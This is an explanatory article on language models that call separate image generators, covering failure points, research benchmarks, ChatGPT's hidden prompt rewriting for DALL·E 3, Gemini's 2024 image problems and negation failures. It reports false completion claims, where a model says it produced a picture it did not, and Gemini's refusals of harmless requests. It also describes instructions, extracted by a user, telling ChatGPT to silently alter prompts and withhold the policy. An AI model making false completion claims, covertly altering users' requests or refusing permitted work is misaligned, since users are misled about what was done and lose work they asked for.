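# Language models that use a separate image generator as a tool: how reliably it works and how it fails

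## How a text-output model gets a picture made

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. Many can also read images, but a good number, including some of the leading systems of 2026, output only text. These are text-output models. When somebody asks one for a picture, the picture has to come from an image generator, a separate model that turns a written prompt into a picture.

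The language model requests a picture with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the arguments to give it. The software around the model, known as the harness, has to read the call, run the image generator and return the result. The user usually sees only one assistant in a chat window, and depends on it to request the picture, word the request well and report accurately what came back.

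The alternative is native image output, where the model that reads the request also produces the picture. Such a model can still draw badly or describe its picture wrongly, but it avoids the faults that come from calling a separate generator and waiting for the result.

### Which models need a separate generator

A developer's list of output types is a better guide than a product's name to which arrangement the product uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the company's leading models, gives text and images as inputs and text as the only output. It lists image generation as a tool, alongside web search and a code interpreter. OpenAI's guide to that tool pairs GPT-6 Astra with gpt-image-2.5-sunburst, one of a family of image generators called GPT Image. This is the company's normal arrangement. In August 2026 its catalogue, OpenAI's *Models*, gave text as the output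 of all the latest models and listed the GPT Image models separately.

Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI, works in much the same way. According to xAI's developer guide *Image Generation Tool*, Grok 4.7 calls an image generator named Grok Imagine. Despite the shared name, the language model itself appears to produce only text. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's newer trading name, SpaceXAI, describes the previous version as "primarily a text model" that accepts text and images and produces text. The computer-vision company Roboflow lists text-only output for Grok 4.7 as well.

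A third tool comes from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter offers the tool for "any model", so a developer can attach it even to a language model whose makers never planned for images.

The two arrangements are less distinct than these examples suggest. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* describes the image generator of that name, which the company shut down in October 2026, as a "natively multimodal language model", so the tool was itself a language model with native image output. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the model's launch in April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that its pictures came from a variant of GPT-4o, and that he had expected OpenAI to add them to its ordinary chat interface. OpenAI offered them through a separate image service instead. GPT-4o later appeared on the list of models that could call GPT Image as a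 tool, so a developer could have GPT-4o send a written request to a closely related model.

Whether a model can make pictures therefore depends on what it is connected to. The statement "I can't create images" is true of GPT-6 Astra when it has no tools attached, but false when it has a working image tool.

### One request in six steps

OpenAI's guide illustrates the tool with a request for a gray tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The developer's program sends GPT-6 Astra this request and a notice that an image tool is available. Six things must then go right for the user to get the picture and a true statement about it.

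The model must first decide whether to call the tool. OpenAI writes that the model "can decide when and how" to generate images. In practice, it outputs either prose or a tool call. The choice is easy for the otter request, which opens by asking for an image. Other requests are less clear, and OpenAI advises users to say "draw" or "edit" rather than "combine" or "merge". If the model makes the wrong choice, the user may get a false claim that it can't make images, or a substitute for the picture, such as a description of a cat and an otter, a prompt to paste into another program, or code that draws a few shapes.

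Next, the call must name a tool that exists and supply arguments in the form the harness expects. These arguments can include choices. Grok picks the aspect ratio for each picture, and OpenAI's tool can either make a new image or edit one already in the conversation. A call with the wrong name or broken formatting never reaches the image generator, and the user may see the call itself printed in the chat as if it were the answer.

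The third step is wording the image prompt, the text sent to the image generator. This text often differs from what the user typed. In OpenAI's example, the language model decides that the scarf belongs to the otter and adds a "heartwarming" style that the user never mentioned. Such rewriting can help, but it can also drop or change something the user cared about. OpenAI and xAI both return the final prompt to the developer, who can check it afterwards. The generator may receive more than this prompt, however. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Question regarding the image generation models Responses API*, one user reports that the tool also passes along much of the earlier chat, including images unrelated to the current request, and calls this behaviour "highly-undocumented".

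The fourth step is rendering, which the language model does not control. *Image generation*, the longer of OpenAI's two guides, lists several ways it can go wrong. OpenAI filters both the prompt and the finished picture against its content policy, so it can block a request before the generator starts or after the picture is made. Rate limits and server faults can also stop a request, and a complex prompt may take up to two minutes. Each of these problems produces an error or a delay that software can detect. OpenAI also warns that its generators may have difficulty placing elements precisely. If the generator wrongly puts the scarf around the cat's neck, there is no error or delay, and the harness treats the request as successful.

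The fifth step is to return the result. OpenAI's tool sends the picture back in base64, which represents a file as a long string of ordinary characters, and the developer's program has to decode and save it. OpenAI's sample programs differ in what they do if no picture arrives. The Python and JavaScript versions end without explanation. The Ruby version stops with an error, and it has separate errors for a model that never made the call and for a call that came back without an image. The first fault lies with the language model, and the second lies somewhere after the model's call. The worst failure is an unsignalled one, in which a tool result is marked as successful but contains nothing usable, because nothing then prompts the program or the model to stop.

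Last, the model reports to the user. If the report is honest, the user knows where things stand even when every earlier step has failed. The characteristic fault at this step is a false completion claim, in which the model says it has made or corrected a picture when it has not. Ordinary error checking can miss this. For example, OpenRouter's sample code raises an error only if the response contains "neither text nor a generated image", so a response that announces the otter picture but contains no image would pass.

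### What comes back to the language model

After the image generator renders the picture, the harness may give the language model something different from what the user receives. Whether the model's final report can be true, other than by luck, depends on what the model is given. There are four main possibilities for what it receives.

| What the language model receives | What it can truthfully report | What it would be guessing |
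| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture, in a form it can read | What the picture shows, including a missing scarf | Whether this is what the user had in mind |
| A link to the picture | The tool supplied a link | Whether the link works and what the picture shows |
| A status message | The tool reported success, or an error and its stated reason | Anything about the picture itself |
| Nothing, because the picture goes straight to the user's screen | It sent a request | Whether a picture appeared at all |

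OpenRouter's tool returns the word "ok" and an image address when it succeeds, or the word "error" and a reason, such as a content policy block, when it fails. Suppose a model receives only "ok" and an address, and writes that here is the cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf. That description may well be correct, but the model is only restating the user's request, and would have written the same sentence if the scarf in the image were green.

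To report more accurately on a picture it requested, a language model needs to look at the picture first. The OpenAI and xAI systems have the capabilities for this. GPT-6 Astra can read images, and a picture it has requested stays in the conversation, so a user can follow up with "Now make it look realistic". xAI says Grok can generate an image and then edit it within a single request. Neither fact establishes that the model inspects a picture before describing it. An edit needs only a reference to the earlier image, which Grok could pass on without examining the image.

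When OpenAI's filters block a picture, the error can include the stage at which it was blocked and a broad category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI recommends that most apps use these details for logs and support work and keep the main message to the end user generic. There are sensible reasons for this, but it leaves the user with an incomplete explanation, even if everything in it is true. If the harness also withholds the details from the language model, any specific reason the model gives for the failure would be invented.

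While Grok Imagine works, xAI's service sends the developer's program a series of events that runs from "in_progress" through "generating" to "completed". OpenAI's service can send up to three partial versions of the picture. These updates are for the program and its user, so a person may watch the picture take shape while the language model, which will soon describe it, has only the prompt to work from.

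### Automatic and forced calls

By default, the model chooses in the first step whether to call the image generator. This automatic calling suits a general assistant because most messages need no picture. Developers who want a picture every time can force the call. In OpenAI's interface, they set the tool_choice parameter to the image tool, so the model can't answer in prose alone.

A different parameter, action, controls whether the tool creates a new image or edits an existing one. The automatic setting allows either, and a developer can restrict the tool to one. Forcing an edit when the conversation contains no image returns an error. xAI's tool has the same parameter, which xAI describes as a restriction on what Grok may do. A developer can, for example, let Grok create images but not edit existing ones.

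Forcing the call prevents the false denial and most forms of substitution, at least for that request. The other five steps can still fail. The generator can refuse, the prompt can misplace the scarf, and the model can misreport the result. A forced call also produces a picture when the message doesn't call for one, and a user who writes "thanks, that's lovely" probably does not want another picture. The developer therefore has to know in advance which messages are picture requests, a judgement that the automatic setting leaves to the model.

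Developers can also leave out the language model, since both companies offer direct access to their image generators. xAI recommends this for anyone who already has the exact prompt. The developer's own program then writes the request, so no language model can decline, reword or misdescribe it. Using the generator as a tool is meant for cases where the picture is one step in a longer conversation or task. In one of xAI's examples, Grok searches the web for the winner of the most recent football World Cup and then requests a poster for that team. The generator alone could not do the search, but a wrong search result would also end up in the poster.

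### How reliable is the whole chain?

OpenAI's tool guide once stated that the models it listed could "reliably call the image generation tool when needed". In *Question regarding the image generation models Responses API*, a developer quoted the sentence and asked what it meant. The names of image generators had been inserted in the middle, so it read as though the generators could call the tool. The developer tried using them that way and got an error. Another user worked out that the claim referred to the chat models listed just above it, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI staff later replied that the company had corrected the documentation.

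OpenAI later dropped the word "reliably". In June 2026, its tool guide, *Image generation*, listed twelve models that "support" the tool. By November the phrase was "documented support", while OpenAI's longer guide says that GPT-5 and newer models "should support" it. None of these versions gives a success rate, and neither did the original sentence as the developer quoted it. "Support" presumably means that OpenAI's interface accepts the combination of model and tool, which is a much weaker claim than the earlier one and probably a more accurate description of what OpenAI was promising.

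Even a measured rate of successful calls would cover only the start of the process. For the user, the system is reliable only if the requested picture arrives and the model reports the result accurately. If the generator blocks a request for a picture of an otter and the model says so, the report is honest but the user has no picture. The system also fails if the picture arrives but the model describes a scarf that isn't in it.

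A simple calculation shows why this standard is hard to meet. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, and that success at one step has no bearing on the others. These figures are invented for illustration. The chance that all six succeed is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

or about 74%. Roughly one request in four fails somewhere, although no single step looks bad. Forcing the call, and assuming that this makes the first step certain, raises the total only to 77%. To get the whole chain back up to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

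In practice, the steps are not independent. A badly worded image prompt makes a content block or a misplaced scarf more likely, so failures may cluster in the same requests. But a model that detects a failure can try again. If it caught every fault in the first five steps and retried each failed step once, with the same odds of success, the total would rise from 74% to about 90%. This is optimistic, because a prompt that the filter has blocked once will probably be blocked again. The model must also be able to detect the failure, which it cannot do if it has received only the word "ok".

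## Research systems that gave language models an image generator

OpenAI and xAI now sell language models that call a separate image generator, a design that goes back at least to two research systems from March 2023, Visual ChatGPT and HuggingGPT. The language models in those systems produced only text, so the builders had to put everything about a picture into words, including which picture the user meant. Other researchers then wrote tests for such systems. These tests give the kind of success rates that OpenAI's documentation omits, although most score only the tool call, not the picture.

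### Visual ChatGPT

*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research Asia, connected a GPT-3.5 model to 22 visual models. These included Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, and models that edited pictures, traced edges, wrote captions or answered questions about an image. The language model's only information about these tools came from written instructions, which gave each tool's name, when to use it, the form of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example.

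The system passed pictures between the language model and its tools as file names. When a user uploaded a photo, the harness saved it under a random name and added an invented exchange to the chat history where the user gives the file name and the assistant confirms receipt. The language model never received the photo itself. In one example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower with the same depth, redrawn as a cartoon. The model calls a tool that estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and gets back the name of a new file. It passes that name and a description of a red flower to an image generator, then passes the resulting file's name to a tool that changes the style.

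Each new file name showed where the image came from. For example, ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png is image ui3c, which shows the edges of image o0ec, which derives from the original nji9dcgf. A model that could not see could use these names to tell several versions of a picture apart, as long as it copied the names exactly. Wu and colleagues warned that the model might invent file names or facts about a picture, and added an instruction to stick to what the tools returned.

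The harness also added a reminder to every user message that the model must use tools to observe images instead of imagining them, and must pass on specific results instead of a stock reply such as "here you are". The reminder ended with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?", which the model had to answer before doing anything else. The harness then searched the reply for a fixed pattern. If the pattern was missing, the harness could treat the entire reply as the final answer and run no tool.

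Wu and colleagues removed parts of the instructions one at a time to see what each contributed. Without a tool's name, the model guessed until it found a real tool or caused an error. Without a clear note on when to use each tool, it replaced an object when the user wanted a change of style. Without the input format, it supplied the wrong arguments. These are single illustrated cases, so they show that these faults can happen, but not how often.

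Writing the tool descriptions also took time and expertise, requests that needed several models were slow, and the language model could read only a limited number of descriptions at once. Wu and colleagues admitted that some pictures were unsatisfactory, partly because the visual models failed and partly because the prompting was unstable. They proposed a component that would compare the result with what the user wanted and correct it, but left this for later work.

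### HuggingGPT

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model a far larger choice of tools. It used ChatGPT to choose among the AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models with written descriptions.

HuggingGPT planned the whole job before running any tools, whereas Visual ChatGPT chose one tool at a time. HuggingGPT's language model turned the request into a structured list of tasks, each with a type, a number, its inputs, and the numbers of any tasks that had to finish first. One example in the model's instructions uses an existing image to make a picture of a girl reading a book. Task 0 detects the pose of the figure in that image. Task 1 makes the new picture from the words "a girl reading a book" and a placeholder for task 0's output, which the harness fills in when task 0 finishes.

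For each task, the harness gathered models of the right type, ranked them by downloads and offered the top few to the language model, which chose one. The harness then ran the chosen models and returned the results, which the language model used along with the plan to write a reply.

Shen and colleagues tested the planning by itself. For requests with a single task, such as "Show me a funny image of a cat", they used GPT-4's answers as the key, and GPT-3.5 chose the same type of task 53% of the time. On 46 harder requests that people had labelled, GPT-4 planned correctly 41% of the time when the tasks formed a simple sequence and 58% when they branched.

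Human judges also followed 130 requests through the whole system, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. They passed 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices, yet the system resolved only 63% of the requests. If the two passing rates were independent, about 86% of requests should have reached the last stage in good order, so something else must have gone wrong in many cases. One explanation may be that many plans were good enough to run but not to give users what they asked for. On a stricter rating, the judges considered only 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices rational, and these figures multiply to 66%, close to the final result.

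HuggingGPT had the same problems as Visual ChatGPT with speed and the length of tool descriptions. Shen and colleagues also warned that the language model sometimes ignored its instructions, which could make the program fail partway through.

### Tests of the tool call

*GPT4Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) includes a test that covers Visual ChatGPT's 23 tools and eight new ones. Twelve of the 31 tools make or alter images. The test has 1,170 items on the original tools, about 50 per tool, and 652 on the new ones. On each item, the model gets separate marks for deciding correctly whether to use a tool, naming the right one and filling in its arguments. On the original tools, GPT-3.5 made the right decision 93.5% of the time and named the right tool 96.1% of the time, but scored 78.0% for arguments.

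Training can provide much of this skill. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, at first judged correctly whether it needed a tool in 69% of items but named the right tool in only 25%, and 12% of its calls passed as a whole. After training on 71,000 examples, 94% passed. When Yang and colleagues left out the examples of ordinary conversation that needed no tool, the pass rate fell by about three percentage points, which they attributed to the model calling tools too readily.

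HuggingGPT's designers produced a larger test. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, assembled 17,331 samples and 103 tools: 23 types of AI model from Hugging Face, 40 multimedia tools and 40 everyday services such as shopping. They scored the choice of tools with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the chosen tools that were right, with recall (R), the share of the right tools that the model chose:

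F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a request needs pose detection and an image generator, and the model chooses both but adds a captioning tool, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. GPT-4 had the best scores, with 81.5 out of 100 for choosing Hugging Face tools, 77.3 for naming the arguments those tools needed, and 60.9 when their values also had to be right. Requests that needed a single tool were easier, and on those the score for correct names and values rose to 74.1.

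TaskBench tests a model's plan without running it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *m&m's* that its tools have no working software behind them and its input images are placeholders. Their own test has 33 working tools and 882 requests, most of which need three tools in a row. Image generation appeared so often in their first collection that they removed some examples to balance it. They scored ten language models on the choice of tools, the names of the arguments and the share of plans that ran.

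Planning the whole task at once, as in HuggingGPT, consistently beat planning one step at a time, although the gap was smaller for stronger models. Feedback from automatic checks and from running the plan helped the models write plans that ran and use the right argument names, but did not necessarily improve their choice of tool. An error message can show that a call is malformed, but if the model calls a captioning tool when the user wanted a new picture, the tool works normally and returns no error.

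A smaller test, GTA, has 252 images and 229 tasks, each taking two to eight steps. Its tools include image generation, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). But *ReGRPO* (2026), which uses GTA to evaluate a training method, describes it mainly as a test of reading images such as receipts, charts and screenshots. *ReGRPO* scores valid tool calls, successful execution and correct answers separately, but none of these scores shows how well a generated picture fits a request.

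| Test and language model | Choosing the tool | Filling in the arguments | Finishing the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues, HuggingGPT: GPT-3.5 | 93.9% of choices passed | Not scored | 63.1% of requests resolved |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT4Tools: GPT-3.5, original tools | 96.1% | 78.0% | Picture not scored; 84.8% of calls passed |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT4Tools: trained Vicuna-13B, original tools | 97.6% | 91.4% | Picture not scored; 94.1% of calls passed |
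| Shen and colleagues, TaskBench: GPT-4, Hugging Face tools | F1 of 81.5 | F1 of 60.9 | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues, TaskBench: GPT-4, multimedia tools | F1 of 90.9 | F1 of 72.3 | Not tested |

The tests use different requests and scoring rules, so the scores in the table can't be used to rank the models. In every test that scores both choosing tools and filling in their arguments, the models did worse at filling in arguments. This matters for pictures because the image prompt is itself an argument. None of these figures measures image creation separately. In GPT4Tools, for instance, about 50 items involve making a picture from a text description alone, but their results are included in the overall average.

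### Why a correct call can produce the wrong picture

A test can accept a faulty image prompt. Yang and colleagues compare the model's prompt with a reference prompt using BLEU, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the words and short phrases they share. For a tool that needs only a text description, the prompt passes if it scores above 0.5. Suppose the reference is "a photo of a yellow flower in a glass vase on a wooden table", and the model writes "red" instead of "yellow". Most of the phrases still match, so the prompt scores about 0.78 under the usual form of BLEU and passes, although the flower will be the wrong colour. An accurate prompt in quite different words could fail.

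The rule is looser still for a tool that needs both an input image and a description. The argument score is then the average of the two parts, and the file path earns full marks if it has the same suffix as the reference. The average is therefore

(1 + BLEU) / 2,

which is above 0.5 whenever the descriptions have any measurable overlap. This may be why GPT-3.5 passed 84.8% of items with an average argument score of only 78.0%.

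Ma and colleagues took more care over the prompts in their reference answers. For example, they had GPT-4 expand "a shark" into "a child-friendly book cover image of a shark" to match the user's request. But their main scores cover the names of arguments, not their contents, so a model that sent only "a shark" would score just as well.

Even when the prompt is perfect, the generator can return a valid file with the wrong contents. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user supplied an image and asked for a picture of real people based on its edges, but Visual ChatGPT returned a picture that had little to do with the request. The picture alone does not show whether the language model sent a bad call or the generator drew a good one badly. LLaVA, which can read images but not make them, substituted a caption for the requested picture.

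### A test that checks the finished product

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks what the user would receive. It has 100 tasks and 324 tools, including four image-generation tools that run on Seedream 4.0. In 33 of the tasks, the model must create something such as an advertisement, a slide or artwork for a game. Ordinary programs check file names and formats, and a model that can read images judges the visual requirements. A task counts as solved only if every check passes.

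A correct call to the image generator is only a small part of one task, in which the model makes a welcome slide for a hotel guest named Leo, who is turning ten and loves astronauts. The slide will appear on the television in his room and needs a greeting, the hotel's logo and a picture of Leo. The model has to turn a photo of him into a picture of him in a spacesuit on the moon, with a spaceship beside him and a blue starry sky behind. Under its instructions, the model must generate the picture again if the first attempt does not meet the requirements.

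The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 41% of all tasks, while people solved 94%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 32%. On the hardest creation tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus solved 15% and the other two solved none. Choosing the wrong tool and passing invalid arguments were still the most widespread problems, even though these models were three years newer than those in Visual ChatGPT. Stronger models made fewer of these basic mistakes, and more of their remaining failures came from misreading images or stopping without a proper check.

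Liu and colleagues found that models often made a plausible edit and stopped without visually checking the result. Some models checked only that the file existed or had the right dimensions. This would catch a missing picture of Leo, but not a picture of Leo without a spaceship.

TOBench does not score image generation separately, and many of its tasks also involve documents, audio or video, so the 41% does not measure how often a model delivers a requested picture. The results include GPT-5.2, which solved 22%, but predate the newest systems, such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7.

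### How much the language model changes the picture

In *Generating Storytelling Images with Rich Chains-of-Reasoning*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) paired different language models with the same image generator. They wanted single pictures that tell a story through visual clues, such as a couple stuck in traffic outside a stadium with a clock showing that the match has already begun. The language model invented and described a scene, and the generator drew it. Each combination of models produced 30 stories, with one picture per story.

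The table gives the results with GPT-image-1 at medium quality and the more detailed of two sets of instructions. Both scores are out of 100 and measure how rich a story the picture tells. An automatic system gave one score, and three human raters gave the other.

| Language model | Automatic score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
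| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7 | 52.4 |

Changing the language model alone changed the automatic score by more than 25 points. Replacing GPT-image-1 with OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 changed it by nine points at most, and by almost nothing when GPT-4.1 wrote the stories. On the automatic score, the two best language models came close to human illustrators, whose pictures scored 57.6. But human raters preferred the illustrators' pictures and gave them 66.7.

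Training had a similarly large effect. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on stories written by GPT-4.1 and left the image generator unchanged, the automatic score rose from 34.2 to 58.7 and the human score from 32.1 to 61.1. The instructions also affected the results, and GPT-4.1's automatic score was only 40.7 with a simpler set.

The choice of language model could also affect whether the image generator produced a picture at all. With the simpler instructions, GPT-image-1 produced a picture for 83% of the 30 stories from Qwen2.5-1.5B and for all 30 from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of about five pictures.

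These results probably overstate the language model's influence on an ordinary request. Here it invented the whole scene, whereas a user who asks for a cat hugging an otter has already chosen the main content. The scores also measure how rich the story is rather than how faithfully the generator draws it. GPT-image-1 followed the stories more closely than DALL·E 3 did, although their main scores differed only slightly. In one comparison, GPT-image-1 correctly drew a sign reading "Strawberries: Buy One Get One Free", and DALL·E 3 did not. Llama-3.2-1B's score is also misleading, because the model copied many of the examples in its instructions.

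Most short requests leave the language model to decide details such as the background, lighting and style. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model makes these decisions in two stages before the image generator produces anything. The model first rewrites the request as a fuller description, then turns that description into a plan of objects, regions and layout for the image generator.

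*GenAgent* (2026) tests whether this kind of preparation improves the picture. Its model, GenAgent, reasons about a request and calls a separate image generator, either FLUX.1-dev or the stronger Qwen-Image. GenAgent substantially improved the generators' results on GenEval++, whose prompts combine requirements for colour, number, position and size, and on two other tests that cover world knowledge and surreal scenes.

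These results do not show how a pipeline compares with native image output. Even a comparison on the same prompts would be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of system also differ in their training and in the part that draws the picture. A pipeline's result depends on both of its models, and its designers can improve it by replacing only the generator. GenEval++ also uses requests that are clearly for pictures and judges only the images, so it cannot detect a false denial or a false completion claim.

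## ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 and Gemini with Imagen: prompts changed on the way

GenAgent's results suggest that a language model can improve a picture by preparing the request first. OpenAI had already built this step into a consumer product in October 2023, when it added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. Users told GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, what they wanted, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3.

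OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report, gives two purposes for rewriting users' prompts. The first was to add detail to vague requests so that they would produce more compelling pictures. The second was to make requests comply with OpenAI's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. A user who got an unexpected picture could not easily tell which kind of change had caused it.

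### One request, four prompts

In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked ChatGPT for "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT sent DALL·E 3 four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. All four kept the pelican, the monocle and the race, and three added yachts.

He then wrote "More like the first one please", which an image generator could not follow without seeing the conversation. ChatGPT turned it into four complete prompts, all for photos. When he asked for a walrus as well, ChatGPT correctly described two animals in each new prompt, but in one picture DALL·E 3 drew a single creature with a pelican's feathers and a walrus's tusks.

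Willison also inspected the tool calls in the data that ChatGPT sent to his browser. Each call contained a list of prompts, an image size and sometimes a seed, a number that fixes the generator's random choices. He gave ChatGPT the seed of an earlier picture and asked for bow ties on both characters. The new prompt differed from the old one only in the bow ties, and the new picture was close to the original, apart from an unrequested top hat and small changes to the boats.

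Much of this behaviour followed from instructions that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. The company had not published them, but another user had extracted a long version and Willison reproduced it. He thought the model was unlikely to have made them up, because language models are good at repeating text they have received. Several of the instructions also match the system card. By default, ChatGPT had to write four prompts, make them as varied as possible and begin each with the type of image, which explains the pelican's four styles.

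After DALL·E 3 finished, ChatGPT received another message that the pictures were already on the user's screen, with an instruction not to list the prompts in its reply. The message did not describe the pictures, so ChatGPT had little besides its own prompts on which to base a description. Users could read a prompt by clicking on its picture, but nothing in the conversation itself showed them that their words had changed.

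### Names, artists and unspecified people

Under the leaked instructions, ChatGPT had to "silently modify" any description that named or hinted at a specific person, even if the user had asked it not to change the prompt. It had to use a generic description and avoid titles that could identify the person, so "president" became "politician". In a similar example from the system card, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same.

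If a prompt named an artist who had worked within the past 100 years, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. If the user asked about the change, ChatGPT could say that it was unable to refer to the artist, but could not mention the policy. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls the arrangement "essentially a stealth moderation system". OpenAI had described the practice publicly, but a user who asked for a picture of Kim Jong-un and got one of a stranger with a ukulele would not necessarily learn why.

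OpenAI had other safeguards too. ChatGPT could refuse a request outright, and separate software checked the user's messages, searched for forbidden words and examined the finished pictures. OpenAI tested the whole system on 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component blocked another 29.0% after ChatGPT had agreed to help. Only 0.7% resulted in a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced a picture without one.

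In the early trial, most of the people DALL·E 3 drew appeared white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe people more diversely when the user had left the details open. The leaked instructions required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender. A request for a portrait of a veterinarian could therefore lead to several prompts, each describing a different kind of person.

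This correction sometimes went too far, especially in early versions. One prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes was rewritten to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with the user's preferences. Even one added word can affect more than the person it describes. When two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park differed only in the word "Japanese", the background changed along with the man.

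OpenAI also tried having another language model revise ChatGPT's rewritten prompts. On the company's own measure of how well prompts followed its guidelines, this raised the score from 64.0 to 75.3 with GPT-4 and to 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched without this extra step after weighing speed, performance and user experience.

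### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had similar trouble in February 2024 with its chat assistant, Gemini, which used a separate generator, Imagen 2, to make images. Within three weeks of the image feature's launch, people were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024), and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. On 22 February, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had paused the feature.

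The next day, Google published an explanation by Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He said Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He said Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

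According to Raghavan, two things went wrong. The first was that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The problem with the potato kings was similar, in that a correction designed for open-ended requests was applied to a request that didn't need it. Historical requests are difficult because they can be specific without mentioning race. "A Viking warrior" names no ethnicity, so a simple rule that looks for missing details would add one, although the historical setting already narrows the choice.

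The second fault was that the model became too cautious over time, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing to answer them. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google turned off pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring them, but Raghavan did not promise that the improved version would be free of embarrassing results.

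Raghavan says only that Google "tuned" the feature. It is reasonable to guess that Gemini secretly added words such as "diverse" to users' prompts, since ChatGPT demonstrably made such additions, but his account does not establish this. Google might have changed the instructions for the language model that wrote the prompts, or it might have trained Imagen 2 to vary the people it drew. In the second case, the user's exact words could have produced the same Vikings. We cannot tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right, and the refusals could also have come from more than one part of the system.

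### The room with no elephant

A language model can also spoil a picture by repeating the user's words too faithfully. In the best-known example, users asked for a room with no elephant in it and, for a time, often got a room with an elephant.

Suppose the language model responds to this request with the following invented image prompt: "A bright living room with a sofa and a large window. There is no elephant in the room." The language model has correctly passed on the user's request for no elephant, but the generator still draws one beside the sofa. A prompt that stopped after "window" would have been much more likely to work, because generators rarely put an elephant in a living room unless the prompt mentions one.

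*No elephants*, a March 2025 post on the blog One Useful Thing, attributes the error to the "less intelligent" system that drew the picture from the language model's prompt. That system responded to the word "elephant" wherever it appeared. This is likely because image generators learn from captioned pictures, and captions usually mention what a picture contains, so the word "elephant" appears mostly with pictures of elephants.

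In *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, Gary Marcus argues more broadly from the same example that these systems do not deeply understand their inputs and that negation remains a problem for them. The image prompt would help decide between the two explanations. If it contains "no elephant", the language model preserved the user's meaning and the generator lost it. If it describes a scene with an elephant, the language model made the mistake. Marcus's practical complaint holds in both cases, since the user asked for something simple and did not reliably get it.

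Marcus acknowledged that the failure did not always recur, and users in *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, also reported occasional successes. One user asked for a room without a bear rug and received a bear and a rug. The request worked after the user added "Forget everything you know about what a room looks like", though repeating the original request might have worked too.

Asking for a correction could make the image worse. In a comment on Language Log's *Another elephant in the room*, a reader describes getting an unwanted tiny elephant from Microsoft's assistant Copilot. After a follow-up message, Copilot said an elephant "might have sneaked in" and promised "a truly empty room", but then produced a room with a bigger elephant. If the second prompt to the image generator also mentioned elephants, it carried the same risk as the first.

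*No elephants* appeared just after Google and OpenAI had introduced native image output in their chat assistants, and it concluded that users were now "guaranteed no elephants". Later tests do not support a guarantee. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, made pairs of pictures, one from a prompt that asked for something and one from a prompt that ruled it out. Automatic checkers scored how strongly the thing appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other:

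sensitivity to negation = score when requested − score when ruled out.

A generator would score 1 if it always drew the thing on request and always left it out when told to, and about 0 if it ignored the negation. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, compared with an average of 0.027 for three open models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar advantage over the open models on a smaller set, but both companies' models still scored far below 1.

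The scores are low partly because the checkers often missed changes that people could see. Even so, human raters saw the forbidden thing in 87.3% of the relevant pictures from two of the open models. They did not rate the OpenAI or Google pictures. GPT-Image-1.5 is still available in OpenAI's image tool, but the test does not cover the company's newer GPT Image 2.5 models.

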